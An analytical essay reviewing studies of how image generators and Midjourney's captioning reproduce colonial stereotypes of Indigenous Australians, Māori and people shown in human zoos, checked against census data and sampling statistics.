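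The other two rows are weaker evidence because neither prompt ruled out outdoor settings in the way that "caps" ruled out a headdress. "At work" does not specify an office, and many people of every background work outdoors or socialise on the grass. No single picture of this kind is false. But if the contrast between the two sets holds across all the pictures, it is stereotyping, because the model connected one group with desks and apartments and the other with twigs and bare ground.

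The researchers go further and see in these pictures an old Western view of Indigenous people as poor and backward. They may be right about the pattern's origin. But rural places are not necessarily poor, and sitting on the ground is not a sign of poverty, so a viewer who reads the pictures this way is partly supplying the association.

By the same standard, the Papua New Guinean result is less secure than its scores suggest, because no prompt in that part of the study named an item of clothing. "Person from Papua New Guinea on a flight" doesn't specify clothes, although common sense rules out most of what the model produced. A prompt for a Papua New Guinean in a suit would have been equivalent to the cap test.

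For the cap test, the paper prints selected pictures but does not report how many of the 25 showed feathers, a cap, or both. Counting them would not have required CLIP or any knowledge of Indigenous dress. Even if none of the 25 showed a cap, the true share of pictures with one could be as high as about 11% (at 95% confidence, treating the pictures as independent draws).

The word "cap" is also slightly ambiguous. The Haudenosaunee, a confederacy of nations in the north-east of the continent, traditionally wear a fitted, feathered cap called the *gustoweh*. If some pictures showed a similar cap, the model arguably followed the prompt. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, and specifying "baseball caps" in the prompt would have removed the ambiguity.

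### Who read the pictures

All four researchers grew up in India. In their positionality statement, a note on how their backgrounds may affect their work, they call their reading of the pictures subjective and encourage readers to form their own. But most readers can judge only the examples the researchers selected, because anyone who wants to see the full sets has to ask the first author. The researchers withheld them out of a reasonable concern that developers might scrape the pictures and train new models on the same stereotypes.

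How much this matters depends on the claim. People who aren't Native American can still tell a feathered headdress from a baseball cap, or a campfire from a legislative chamber. But an outsider may not know whether the "sticks" in the work pictures are digging sticks, clapsticks, parts of a spear or nothing in particular, and so may be unable to tell whether the picture is a stereotype based on something real or an invention.

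The paper's introduction describes feathered headgear on Indigenous people from both the USA and Australia, but the paper does not identify which people's headgear it was. If the Australians were wearing headgear from the North American Plains, the pictures would show cultural flattening as well as exoticism, which would be a much worse error.

The two versions of the paper show how uncertain such readings can be. A caption in the longer version describes Egyptians cooking in a *nemes*, the striped headcloth of the pharaohs, while the caption in the conference version by Ghosh and colleagues describes them in turbans. An ordinary Egyptian cook may wear a turban, but the *nemes* is about 2,000 years out of date.

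Even people from the right country can miss such errors. In a group of Swiss raters in *Back to the Communities*, the only Swiss German consistently marked down pictures that presented Bavarian lederhosen as Swiss, but the Swiss French raters did not notice the mistake. Ghosh and colleagues had the same difficulty judging pictures of their own country. Their pictures of people from India's north-east, a region with many tribal peoples, kept showing red clothing. They suspected that red was common in traditional dress there but did not feel qualified to say so.

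Outsiders are more likely to overlook errors than to invent them, at least where the picture plainly contradicts the prompt, so the study probably understates how much is wrong with the Indigenous pictures. It also gives little detail about what is wrong.

### DALL-E 3 and newer generators

The researchers print DALL-E 3 pictures next to the Stable Diffusion ones to suggest that the problem is not limited to one model. With only one picture per prompt, the comparison can illustrate the problem but not measure it. OpenAI began replacing DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT with a newer generator in late March 2025, while the researchers were still collecting pictures, so some may come from the newer system.

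Prompt revision is a bigger complication. Stable Diffusion XL has no built-in revision step, so when it produced a headdress, the fault lay in the image model, including its text encoder. DALL-E 3 does revise prompts, but Ghosh and colleagues do not report the revised versions.

Those rewrites often add the word "traditional". Alsudais found it in 88% of DALL-E 3's revised prompts for couples cooking at home, though his own prompt did not contain it. It appeared in 32% of the revised prompts for people drinking coffee and 1% of those for people working on a laptop. Some of these additions describe the food rather than the clothes, but the word was still in 50% of the revised prompts that produced pictures with traditional dress, compared with 17% of the rest.

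Prompt revision treats Australia similarly. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, sent 280 everyday prompts to three commercial systems, with and without a named country, and listed the words that revision added unusually often for each country. DALL-E 3's ten most distinctive additions for Australia included "aboriginal", "boomerang", "kangaroo", "outback" and "koala", though none of the original prompts mentioned Aboriginal people. A prompt for an opposition politician in Australia came back with the Sydney Opera House in the background and a koala in the foreground. Among these additions, "aboriginal" looks more like scenery than an attempt to include Aboriginal Australians. If DALL-E 3 shows an Indigenous Australian at home in traditional dress, the language model that revises prompts may have added the dress.

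To separate the effects of prompt revision and image generation, Urman and colleagues also gave original prompts and the versions revised for GPT-Image-1.5, a newer OpenAI system, to two image models that have no revision step, one of them a faster variant of Stable Diffusion XL. For Australia, the outback and kangaroos stood out only in pictures from the revised prompts. For India, the image models added bindis (forehead marks) and dhotis (wrapped cloths worn by men) even with the original prompts. Either stage can introduce a stereotype. The feathered headgear from Stable Diffusion XL is similar to the bindis and dhotis because it appeared without any prompt revision.

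The cap test used Stable Diffusion XL, a 2023 model that was already old when the researchers ran the test, but work on newer systems suggests that the general tendency persists. Alsudais picked one country whose soccer players had appeared in traditional, impractical clothes and generated ten more pictures, five with Gemini 3 Pro Preview and five with DALL-E 3. Nine of the ten again showed players in such clothes. In *Going PLACES* (2026), a project in which people from the Global South tried to get models to produce harmful pictures, participants who asked for everyday scenes from their own areas got images of poverty and dirt. Models also replaced some local concepts with the nearest Western equivalent, the reverse of what happened in the cap test.

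Newer systems revise prompts for Australia a little differently. Urman and colleagues tested Google's Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5 in March and April 2026. The revised prompts still added kangaroos and the outback, but neither "aboriginal" nor "boomerang" was among their ten most distinctive words. This could mean less stereotyping, or that Aboriginal people are being left out again.

Neither Alsudais nor Urman and colleagues used the word "Indigenous" in a prompt, so their results do not show whether a current generator would give an Indigenous American a cap. A researcher could find out for any given model by running two prompts and counting the caps.

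## An Aboriginal Australian's house in five image generators

In May 2024, Tama Leaver and Suzanne Srdarov of Curtin University in Western Australia compared pairs of prompts about people and houses in five commercial tools, a year before Ghosh and colleagues ran similar tests of the word "Indigenous", mainly in one open model. Meta AI produced a suburban brick home with a lawn and a swimming pool for "an Australian's house", and a grass-roofed hut on red dirt for "an Aboriginal Australian's house". *Generative Imaginaries of Australia* (Leaver and Srdarov, 2025) calls generative AI "something of a cultural time machine" because it revives old caricatures of the country.

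Generated images of houses are easier to check than those of faces because the census records what kind of dwelling people live in. Anyone can compare the hut with official figures without having to guess a person's ancestry from a picture.

### Fifty-five short prompts

The five tools were Adobe Firefly, DALL-E 3, Meta AI, Midjourney and DreamStudio, a commercial front end for Stable Diffusion. The researchers had also planned to use Google's Gemini, but it did not generate pictures of people at the time. They entered 55 prompts, left every setting at its default and kept the first output for each prompt, which was one picture from DALL-E 3 and four from tools such as Meta AI and Firefly.

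This gave them about 700 pictures. In a companion article, *Generative AI Glitches*, Srdarov and Leaver (2024) report just over 800 from the same number of prompts and date the work to early 2024. The mismatch has no obvious explanation, but it doesn't affect any particular finding. Either total works out to only two or three pictures for each of the 275 combinations of prompt and tool, whereas Ghosh and Caliskan made 50 for every prompt.

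The researchers kept the prompts as short as possible, so the tools had to fill in nearly everything. They then added words to see which ones changed the picture, for example changing "child" to "innocent child" and "Australian child". The aim was to see what an everyday user would see, according to *Rupturing Digital Childhoods and Parenting in Australia* (Leaver, Third and colleagues, 2025), a set of conference papers that includes one on this project. The researchers therefore mostly interpreted the pictures one by one instead of coding a large set and calculating percentages.

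Short prompts are a good way to find a tool's default outputs, but two or three pictures are too few to show how often it produces a hut. A short prompt also cannot show whether the hut is exoticism or only a stereotyped default. Asking for "an Aboriginal Australian's brick house in Brisbane" would test that, much as the prompt for caps tested it for feathered headgear.

### The brick house and the hut

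The hut in Meta AI's picture has "Aboriginal-style" art on its outside walls and a fire pit in front. Meta AI returned four pictures per prompt, so the published hut is presumably one of four. But Leaver and colleagues describe the other results in similar terms, with larger, wealthier and more suburban homes for "an Australian's house", and rural poverty and "shack-like houses" for the Aboriginal version. In *‘Australiana’ images made by AI are racist and full of tired cliches*, an article for general readers, Leaver and Srdarov report that this contrast came up repeatedly in all the generators they tested. Five companies made these tools, so a quirk in one company's product cannot explain the contrast.

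The hut is more telling than the red dirt, because most of the pictures of Australian houses also included red sand and gum trees. Adding "Aboriginal" to the prompt mainly changed the building and how wealthy its owner seemed.

A user who adds "Aboriginal" to such a short prompt may well want to see some difference in the picture. An illustrator could show that difference by putting an Aboriginal family on the veranda or an Aboriginal flag in the window, and would have no reason to replace the brick with grass.

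The hut has some historical basis, because some Aboriginal peoples built thatched or bark shelters before colonisation. But the prompt doesn't specify the past, so the picture erases present-day life as well as stereotyping the people. The generic art on the walls also flattens Aboriginal cultures somewhat, because designs belong to particular peoples and places.

### What the census shows

The Australian Bureau of Statistics estimates that 15.4% of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people lived in remote or very remote areas in June 2021. Far more lived in major cities:

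| Where people lived, June 2021 | Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander | Non-Indigenous |
|---|---|---|
| Major cities | 40.8% | 73.4% |
| Inner regional areas | 24.8% | 17.5% |
| Outer regional areas | 19.0% | 7.7% |
| Remote areas | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| Very remote areas | 9.4% | 0.4% |

The Brisbane region alone had 114,600 Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander residents, more than the 92,100 in all of very remote Australia.

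The error in the building is even larger. In 2021, 352,041 households had at least one Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander resident, according to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's *Housing circumstances of First Nations people* (2025). Of these households, 80% lived in separate houses, 11% in townhouses or other semi-detached homes, 8% in flats, and about 1% in other dwellings, including caravans, cabins, houseboats, tents and homes attached to shops. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Housing Statistics for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Peoples* (2022) reports that 88% of the separate houses had at least three bedrooms.

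On census night, an estimated 2,320 Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, fewer than 3 in every 1,000, were in improvised dwellings or tents, or sleeping out. This figure measures homelessness and is not evidence that people live in painted huts. If generated images matched the census, about 99 in 100 would show an ordinary house, townhouse or flat.

The figures also suggest how the outback setting could become a stereotype. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people are 11 times as likely as other Australians to live in remote areas, though most do not. If captions mention that people are Aboriginal in outback pictures but leave it out when the person is, for example, an accountant, a model would learn to associate Aboriginal people with the outback. Leaver and colleagues offer a related explanation, that the training pictures tagged as Aboriginal are few and caricatured. They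 inferred this from the outputs because the companies do not disclose the training data.

Housing inequality is real, and a picture showing it would not in itself be a slur. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare reports that 42% of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander households own their home, with or without a mortgage, against 68% of other households. In very remote areas, 55% of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander households have at least one major structural problem, such as large cracks in the walls, and 55% of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people live in overcrowded homes. More than half of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander households in remote areas rent social housing. The grass hut misrepresents even the poorest housing and makes a shortage of decent homes look like a traditional way of life. An honest picture of hardship in these areas might show a rented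 house with cracked walls and too few bedrooms.

### Mothers, fathers and children

Leaver and Srdarov found no First Nations mothers in any picture of Australian women unless the prompt specified them. "An Australian mother" usually produced a white, blonde woman in neutral colours, holding a baby in a pleasant room. When the prompts did not mention Aboriginal people, the fathers were all white, and they were more often outdoors than the mothers. Some held wild animals instead of children, including one with an iguana, which is not native to Australia.

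The absence of First Nations mothers is weak evidence of a skewed default. If DALL-E 3 returned one picture and each of the other tools four, a single prompt produced about 17. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people are 3.8% of the population, so 17 randomly chosen Australians would include none of them about half the time (0.962¹⁷ ≈ 0.52). It would take 78 pictures to bring that chance below 5%. The near-uniform whiteness is better evidence, because far more than 3.8% of Australians have Asian ancestry. The hut is strong evidence even in a small sample, because almost nobody lives in one and it should hardly ever appear.

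Unlike the other generators, Firefly depicted all its Australian mothers as Asian women. None was in a domestic setting, and some pictures had no visible connection with motherhood. For "an Australian parent", it produced an Asian woman in a flower garden holding a misshapen present with a red bow. These pictures avoid the white default but include no Aboriginal mothers, so depicting fewer white people does not necessarily mean including Indigenous people.

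The gap is wider for children because the Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander population is young. A third of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people are under 15, compared with 18% of other Australians, and they make up about 7% of the country's children by Australian Bureau of Statistics figures. The tools that accepted the prompt "an innocent child", which names no country, almost always drew a white, fair-haired child. Meta AI returned three photorealistic white children and a cartoon of a child with darker skin.

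Several tools refused prompts about children. DALL-E 3 and DreamStudio rejected "child", and Firefly and DreamStudio rejected "an innocent child". Midjourney accepted everything, even "child with a gun". Leaver and colleagues suspect that the companies were guarding against sexualised pictures of children. Because of the refusals, the results for children depend more heavily on the permissive tools and are less representative of all five. The refusals also show which harms the companies had prepared for, since some tools blocked the word "child" while requests for Aboriginal families went through and produced caricatures.

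### The pictures the researchers withheld

The worst results came from prompts for a typical Aboriginal Australian family. Leaver and Srdarov describe "regressive" pictures with "wild", "uncivilised" and sometimes "hostile native" tropes. They chose not to publish them because the pictures perpetuate racist stereotypes and may derive from images of people who have died, material that rightfully belongs to First Nations people.

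The second reason concerns the use of photographs of the dead in training. Many Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities restrict showing such pictures, and Australian broadcasters and museums often display warnings before them. An image generator does not normally paste a stored photograph into its output, so a generated face may not resemble any one person, but the objection to training still applies. Under the principle of Indigenous data sovereignty, Indigenous peoples control the collection and use of data about them, and the researchers conclude that the pictures of houses do not respect this principle either.

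They published the picture of the hut but not those of people, which was sensible. Readers need to see the two houses to judge the contrast, and a picture of a hut doesn't expose anyone's relatives. Publishing the family pictures would have spread the caricature further and let developers collect it for training, a risk that also led Ghosh and colleagues to withhold most of their pictures.

The drawback is that the most serious finding depends on the researchers' descriptions. The researchers could reduce this reliance by letting Aboriginal reviewers examine the pictures privately and publish a count of what they saw, but that would mean asking the reviewers to look at insulting material.

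Emery, a newspaper columnist who spoke to Leaver, gives a fuller description in *The worrying ways AI is teaching your kids about race*. According to the column, adding "Indigenous" to a request for an Australian family produced a bare-breasted woman, dark-skinned people sitting in red dirt and, in one case, feather headdresses in a Native American style. An opinion column is weak evidence of how common such pictures are. But if the description is right, the headdresses are a different kind of error from the hut. Their style comes from another continent, which makes them an example of cultural flattening, much like the Papuan headdress that McMullan and Stasiuk saw on a First Nations man.

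The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, includes the study in its monitor of AI incidents. The entry, *Generative AI Tools Produce Racist and Sexist Stereotypes in Australian Imagery*, classifies the findings as actual harm to communities rather than a potential risk. An AI system wrote the entry's summary. The entry lists the general public and women as "affected stakeholders", but not Aboriginal people.

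### The retest with GPT-5

By August 2025, several of the companies had updated their models. On 10 August, three days after OpenAI released GPT-5, Leaver and Srdarov gave ChatGPT the prompts "draw an Australian's house" and "draw an Aboriginal Australian's house". The first produced a photorealistic red-brick family home. The second produced a cartoonish hut in the outback, with dot-painting patterns in the sky and a fire burning.

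Both prompts used the word "draw", but only the Aboriginal house became a cartoon, so the word alone doesn't explain the difference. A year earlier, Meta AI had similarly made photorealistic images of white children and a cartoon of the darker-skinned child. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but it would be easy to test for one.

These results, which Leaver and Srdarov write "speak volumes", show that the hut had not disappeared. If ChatGPT had been drawing homes in line with the census, the chance of getting a hut on the first try would have been under 1%. But one hut in one attempt gives almost no information about how often it appears, since at 95% confidence the true rate could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. Two pictures therefore cannot show whether OpenAI's system had improved since DALL-E 3, and they provide no evidence about the other four tools.

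It is also unclear which model added the fire and the dots. ChatGPT probably used the image generator that had replaced DALL-E 3, but GPT-5 could have added them by revising the prompt.

Nobody seems to have published a later retest of the two house prompts, but there is related research on newer generators. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) made 3,200 pictures with Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, using four prompts that were neutral about who should appear. Both models had strongly skewed defaults for gender and skin tone. Short prompts therefore probably still produce a narrow range of people, but the study did not cover Aboriginal Australians or their homes. Fifty pictures per prompt from each current tool would be enough to estimate how common the hut still is.

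## Colonial history in Sora and Midjourney

Meta AI and ChatGPT produced huts from another century for the prompt "an Aboriginal Australian's house", which doesn't mention the past. Two studies from 2025 tested models on explicitly historical material. Hellmann (2025), in *Historical images made with AI recycle colonial stereotypes and bias*, asked Sora, an OpenAI generator, for scenes from New Zealand's history. Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues (2025), in *‘We can see a savage’*, gave Midjourney 100 photographs of colonised people whom showmen had put on display, mostly in Europe and the United States, and studied the captions it generated.

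Both studies conclude that the models reproduce the colonisers' view of the people they ruled. Hellmann's study is entirely about Māori but depends on one researcher's reading of the pictures. Alenichev and colleagues counted harms in 2,000 captions, but only three of their photographs show people from Oceania.

### New Zealand in the 1700s

Hellmann, a political scientist at the University of Waikato, wrote open-ended prompts, like Leaver and Srdarov's, covering the 1700s to the 1860s, and published the results in *Kōtuitui*, a New Zealand social science journal. In a summary for general readers, Hellmann quotes two of the prompts, "New Zealand in the 1700s" and "a Māori in the 1860s", and reports that the same prompt gave near-identical pictures "again and again". The summary doesn't give the number of pictures, so it is unclear how often this happened.

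Hellmann attributes the repetition to how generators predict the most likely combination of visual elements. This is only a partial explanation, because each run also involves chance, which should make the pictures differ. Near-identical results suggest that the model connects the prompt with a very narrow range of pictures. Prompt revision of the kind Urman and colleagues studied is another possible cause. Expanding the short prompt in much the same way each time could have added a forest or a cloak.

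For "New Zealand in the 1700s", Sora produced a steep, forested valley in golden light, with a few Māori figures as decoration. The valley has no gardens and no pā, the fortified settlements that Māori defended with ditches, banks and wooden palisades, often on a ridge or headland. Archaeologists have recorded thousands of pā. By the 1700s Māori had also burned off large areas of forest, and they grew kūmara (sweet potato) wherever the climate allowed.

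A forested valley without a village can be accurate, since much of the country looked like that, especially in the mountains, and the prompt doesn't ask for people or buildings. The repetition counts against Sora, because if every run gives wilderness, then wilderness is the system's default for the whole country and the whole century.

Hellmann traces the look of the valley to Romantic landscape painting, particularly the watercolours of John Gully, who emigrated to New Zealand in 1852. Hellmann argues that such paintings helped to justify colonisation by presenting the land as pristine and unclaimed, or *terra nullius* ("nobody's land"). The term fits Australia better, because Britain signed the Treaty of Waitangi with Māori chiefs in New Zealand in 1840, and its English text guaranteed them possession of their lands. But some officials and settlers then argued that Māori owned only the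 land they lived on or cultivated, and that the rest, which would include the valley in Sora's picture, was "waste" land open to colonists.

If Hellmann is right about Gully, the picture's style also comes from the wrong century. Artists who saw New Zealand in the 1700s drew it differently. Sydney Parkinson, who sailed with James Cook, drew a pā on top of an arched rock in 1769. Museums have put many pictures of pā from that period online.

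Other prompts produced depictions of Cook as a calm bringer of civilisation and Māori as timeless figures at the edge of the scene. In fact, Cook's men shot and killed several Māori within days of first landing in New Zealand in October 1769. Scimex's *Colonial bias found in AI-generated images of Aotearoa* (Aotearoa is the Māori name for New Zealand) summarises the pattern as an unchanging Māori world before colonisation, followed by a peaceful and consensual colonial period.

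### A Māori in the 1860s

The prompt "a Māori in the 1860s" produced a sepia studio portrait of a dignified man in a cloak against a plain backdrop. Hellmann compares it to a *carte de visite*, a small photograph mounted on card, which people in the 1800s bought, exchanged and kept in albums. European photographers usually staged these portraits of Māori and supplied props to make the sitter look like an "authentic native".

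The portrait leaves out the events that made the decade important. Fighting broke out in Taranaki in 1860 over a disputed land sale. In 1863 British and colonial troops invaded the Waikato, the centre of the Kīngitanga, a movement that had chosen a Māori king in 1858 to protect Māori land and authority. Later that year the colonial parliament passed a law that let the government confiscate land from tribes it judged to be in rebellion. The government took more than a million hectares, some from people who had not fought, and later returned or paid for part of it. Other Māori fought for the government, and in 1868 four Māori entered Parliament.

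Māori also argued against colonisation in songs and letters. Iti Prendergast's *Political critique and genealogical vision in te oriori a Rihi Puhiwahine, 1870s* (2024) studies the renowned composer Rihi Puhiwahine, who criticised British imperialism and guided her descendants through its effects. The prompt "A Māori in the 1860s" doesn't mention sex, so the output could have shown a woman like her.

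No single portrait could include all this. Cameras of the 1860s needed long exposures and could not capture fighting, so a photograph of someone from that time is quite likely to be a posed portrait. A generator that represents the decade as an old photograph therefore mostly leaves out the wars, whoever the sitter is.

Other models also link periods to particular media, even when the prompt names no people at all. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025), in *Synthetic History*, made 30,000 pictures with three open models, using prompts such as "A person listening to music in the 18th century". They combined 100 activities with ten periods and made ten pictures of each combination per model. A classifier, which was right about 89% of the time on its test pictures, then sorted the results by style. The table shows the most common style for four of the periods and its share of the pictures:

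| Period in the prompt | FLUX.1 Schnell | Stable Diffusion 3 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18th century | Painting, 84% | Painting, 79% | Engraving, 89% |
| 19th century | Painting, 58% | Painting, 64% | Engraving, 61% |
| 1910s | Monochrome photo, 75% | Monochrome photo, 82% | Monochrome photo, 73% |
| 21st century | Colour photo, 84% | Colour photo, 94% | Illustration, 83% |

The painterly valley and the sepia portrait therefore seem to come partly from a general tendency of image models, which would also affect a picture of a Scottish farmer. The match isn't exact, because the models De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić tested mostly produced paintings or engravings for the nineteenth century, whereas Sora produced a photograph. But they did not test Sora or the 1860s.

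These default styles are also hard to override with prompts. When prompts to Stable Diffusion XL asked for photorealism and discouraged monochrome, the share of engravings among images of the nineteenth century fell only from 61% to 51%. For the 1910s, the most common style changed from monochrome photographs to paintings, which the prompts had not requested.

Giving Sora the prompt "a British settler in the 1860s" would help separate the two explanations. If Sora also showed the settler in a sepia studio portrait, the sepia would be tied to the decade rather than to Māori. If it showed him in colour, clearing land or building a house, Hellmann's reading would be much stronger. Hellmann's summary doesn't mention such a comparison.

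It doesn't report any more specific prompts either, such as "a Māori garden below a pā in the 1700s" or "Māori defending Rangiriri in 1863" (a battle in the Waikato invasion). Such prompts would show whether Sora could depict this history when asked, as the prompt for caps did with feathered headgear. Hellmann includes an AI-generated social media post that presents history from a Māori perspective, so at least some generators can depart from the default if the user knows what to request. A pupil who types "New Zealand in the 1700s" for a school project probably doesn't know what to request.

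### A link inferred from resemblance

OpenAI has not disclosed Sora's training data, so the connection to settler painting and studio cards is an inference from how the outputs look. Hellmann considers it "highly likely" that the data included digital archives and online museum collections, where colonial pictures often appear without explanation.

The inference is stronger for the portrait. European photographers took almost every photograph of a Māori person from the 1860s, so a model that had learned what such photographs look like must have learned it from their work or from later copies. The cloak, the pose and the plain backdrop are also fairly specific details.

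Sora's valley could have come from many other sources. Tourist advertising, fantasy films shot in New Zealand and modern landscape photography all often show steep green valleys in warm light, as do generated landscapes of almost anywhere. A colonial tradition may have shaped some of those images too, but its influence on Sora would then be indirect, and Gully's paintings might have contributed nothing. Running the prompt for Norway or Chile would show how much of the picture is specific to New Zealand. Researchers could also run the prompt on an open model with a searchable training collection and check which pictures have captions about early New Zealand.

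Hellmann worries that if such pictures make colonisation look peaceful, viewers may see less reason for Māori claims to political sovereignty, or for redress through the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates breaches of the treaty by the Crown. This is plausible, but Hellmann did not test it by showing the pictures to viewers. Stories about the past have been used in this way without AI. *Settler fantasy and storytelling still shaping Aotearoa* (MacDonald, 2026) describes how the idea that Māori are privileged was used first to justify separating them from their land and later to attack efforts to improve their circumstances.

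### Photographs from human zoos

Human zoos were exhibitions of living people. From the 1870s to the 1930s, organisers in Europe and the United States displayed colonised people in zoos, parks and world's fairs, often in mock villages where they had to act out a supposedly authentic daily life. Millions of people visited. The organisers presented the people on show as savages or cannibals, which flattered the audience and helped justify colonial rule.

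Some of the people on display had been kidnapped. In 1881 a Paris zoo exhibited Kawésqar, an Indigenous people of southern Chile, as savages from the "Land of Fire" to about half a million visitors. At least five of the Kawésqar died during later exhibitions in Zurich. One of the last human zoos was at the 1958 world's fair in Brussels, where a photographer recorded white visitors feeding a Congolese girl over a fence.

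Alenichev and colleagues collected photographs of these exhibitions through Google Images and Pinterest in July 2024. They chose widely shared ones because these were more likely to be in Midjourney's training data. Midjourney's moderation filter rejected 34 of the 134 photographs they tried, leaving 100. Some of the captions contained the word "savages", which the filter evidently did not block.

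Africa Is Country's *When a black viking meets a black slave trader* (2024) uses Midjourney partly because, in an earlier project, the generator filled pictures about global health with white saviours and suffering Black and Brown patients. The essay suggests these tropes could go back to colonial ideas of Africa.

The captions came from Midjourney's "describe" function, which suggests prompts for making similar pictures, so its output is closer to what a Midjourney user would type than to a museum label. Alenichev and colleagues noticed traces of this, such as the phrase "in the style of" and the code that users add to set a picture's proportions. When a caption describes clothing as being in the "style of savages from Africa", the odd phrasing probably comes from the way people write prompts. The same may be true of words such as "dreamy" and "mysterious", which are common in requests for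 striking pictures, but it is a much weaker excuse for the word "savages".

### How the captions were coded

The researchers generated 20 captions for each photograph, or 2,000 in total. They marked words and phrases that fitted any of five kinds of harm, which they had drawn from histories of human zoos and from postcolonial theory (the study of colonialism's cultural legacy). They then generated more captions, up to 80 per photograph, until no new sub-themes appeared. This brought the total to 3,839. The extra captions served only for close reading, so the percentages are shares of the first 2,000:

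| Harm | Number | Share of 2,000 | Examples of what counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural erasure | 1,090 | 54.5% | The wrong people named; clothing called "rags"; a cheerful account of the exhibition |
| Essentialism | 832 | 41.6% | "Tribal", "traditional", loincloths that nobody is wearing |
| Othering | 568 | 28.4% | "Exotic", "primitive", "barbarians" |
| Infantilization | 535 | 26.8% | Adults called children; captives "laughing" or "playing" |
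| Dehumanization | 221 | 11.1% | People described as animals or objects |

Essentialism here means reducing a culture to a few supposedly fixed traits, which is close to stereotyping. Othering means presenting people as strange and inferior to an implied Western "us". Cultural erasure has a broader meaning than usual because it includes cultural flattening, or mistaking one people for another.

The shares add up to 162% because one caption can contain several harms. "Exotic African family", written about people from the Pacific, counts as essentialism, othering and cultural erasure. The researchers found at least three of the five harms in 202 captions.

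The researchers don't report how many captions had no harms, but their other figures imply that at least 1,320 captions, or 66%, contained something they considered harmful. The five harm counts add up to 3,246. If each of the 202 captions with more than two harms had all five, they would account for 1,010. The remaining 2,236 would need at least 1,118 more captions, at no more than two harms each. This assumes that each harm was counted only once per caption. The paper's table refers to "instances", and if one caption could add two instances of the same harm, all these shares would be too high.

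The findings are more serious in some categories than in others. A caption calling people apes or dogs is clearly dehumanizing. But the same category includes captions that described people as "a great cucumber" or a "dark brown boulder", which look more like failures to make out a blurry photograph, and others that described dark skin as black T-shirts. A single word such as "African" or "traditional", which a careful historian might also use, can count as essentialism. The 41.6% therefore includes both racist caricature and vague description.

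The first author did the coding, while the others read the captions and helped refine the scheme. The paper gives no measure of how often a second coder would have agreed. The team, which describes itself as mostly white and based in the West, acknowledges that the coding is subjective, especially for othering and infantilization. The findings about captions that contradict the photographs are more reliable, because anyone can check whether a person in the picture is wearing a loincloth.

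Some captions may also repeat words printed in the photographs. In 17 of the 100, Midjourney tried to interpret a legible original caption, often garbling the French, German or Spanish. One of the paper's most striking parallels is a 1901 photograph of people from Cape Lopez, in present-day Gabon, for which the original and generated captions both include words such as "savages". But the paper acknowledges that Midjourney seems to have used the printed caption in this case. Copying a slur from a postcard is still harmful, but it isn't evidence that the model would have applied the slur without the printed caption.

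This cannot explain the overall result. The 17 photographs account for 340 of the 2,000 captions. Even if all 340 counted as cultural erasure, about 45% of the other 1,660 would still count.

### Kanak women and invented coconuts

Sixty of the sample's 100 photographs show people from Africa, 14 from Asia, and nine from India and Sri Lanka. Only 17 show people from the other regions: five from the polar regions, five from North America, four from South America, and three from Oceania. These include Inuit, Native Americans, Kawésqar, and the Indigenous Kanak people of New Caledonia in the Pacific.

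Alenichev and colleagues use "indigenous" for everyone in the exhibitions, including Somalis and the Ashanti of present-day Ghana, a broader meaning than the UN criteria suggest. Some of the Africans fit the narrower meaning, such as Ota Benga, one of the Mbuti forest people of Congo, who appeared at the 1904 fair in St Louis. The paper gives no percentages by region. Three photographs from Oceania produced only 60 of the coded captions, so 54.5% is not an estimate of how often Midjourney misdescribes Pacific Islanders.

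The Kanak photograph comes from a colonial exhibition in Paris in 1907, where Kanak people from the Loyalty Islands had to pretend to be living ordinary life. In Midjourney's captions, they are an "exotic African family" and a European man in the picture is a relative. In some captions the women wait for food or a man feeds them, although the researchers think the women probably had to cook for the visitors. In another, the women tie the man's hands with a rope, which makes the coloniser the victim.

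Some of these errors are more serious than others. A person who had never heard of human zoos might also see a family preparing a meal, because the organisers staged the scene to look like one. A photograph does not always show that people are captives, and a captioning model would have to recognise the event to mention it. Calling Melanesians African is a clearer error, as is calling the Kawésqar cavemen and describing animal heads, absent from the photograph, hanging from their shoulders.

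The captions also invented details associated with the group they named. They added coconuts, flower skirts, palm trees and shell necklaces when they wrongly identified people as Hawaiian. They described people misidentified as Aboriginal Australians throwing boomerangs, and people misidentified as Native Americans smoking pipes. Models of this type usually write a caption word by word, as a chatbot does, so once "Hawaiian" is in the text, "palm trees" is likely to follow even if the photograph has none.

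### A colonial gaze

Alenichev and colleagues call the overall pattern a "colonial gaze". In studies of colonialism, the term means looking at colonised people from the colonisers' position, in a way that demeans them, exaggerates their differences and erases their own account of themselves. Applied to a model, it means that the model follows old colonial images and hierarchies when it identifies objects and infers how people are related.

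The idea helps connect errors that a simple accuracy score would treat separately. Mistaking a kidnapper for a "caretaker", a grown man for a boy and ceremonial dress for rags are different mistakes, but all favour the people who ran the exhibitions. If the errors were random, some would presumably go the other way and describe the visitors as savages.

Midjourney has no viewpoint of its own, so the metaphor of looking can explain too much. The testable claim is that its captions are closer to colonial descriptions than to modern ones. The researchers support this with selected examples but did not measure it. They could have compared the captions with newspaper reports of the exhibitions and with present-day museum descriptions of the same photographs. They also did not have Midjourney caption old photographs of Europeans, such as villagers in folk costume, so it is unclear how often it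 calls anybody "traditional", "happy" or "poor". Mild words like these need such a comparison, though words like "savages" hardly do.

The paper says its authors "can only speculate" about how colonial language reached the model. They suggest it was copied for a century through newspapers, jokes, museum records and datasets. Their causal claim therefore has the same weakness as Hellmann's.

The two studies complement each other. A reader can compare a Midjourney caption with its photograph and see at once that the photograph has no coconuts. Sora's valley has no original to compare it with, so judging it requires some knowledge of New Zealand in the 1700s. However, Hellmann's prompts resemble what ordinary users might type, whereas few people ask Midjourney to describe a human zoo. Both systems are also dated. Midjourney has replaced version 6, which the study tested, and we can infer little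 from its percentages about the captioning models of late 2026.

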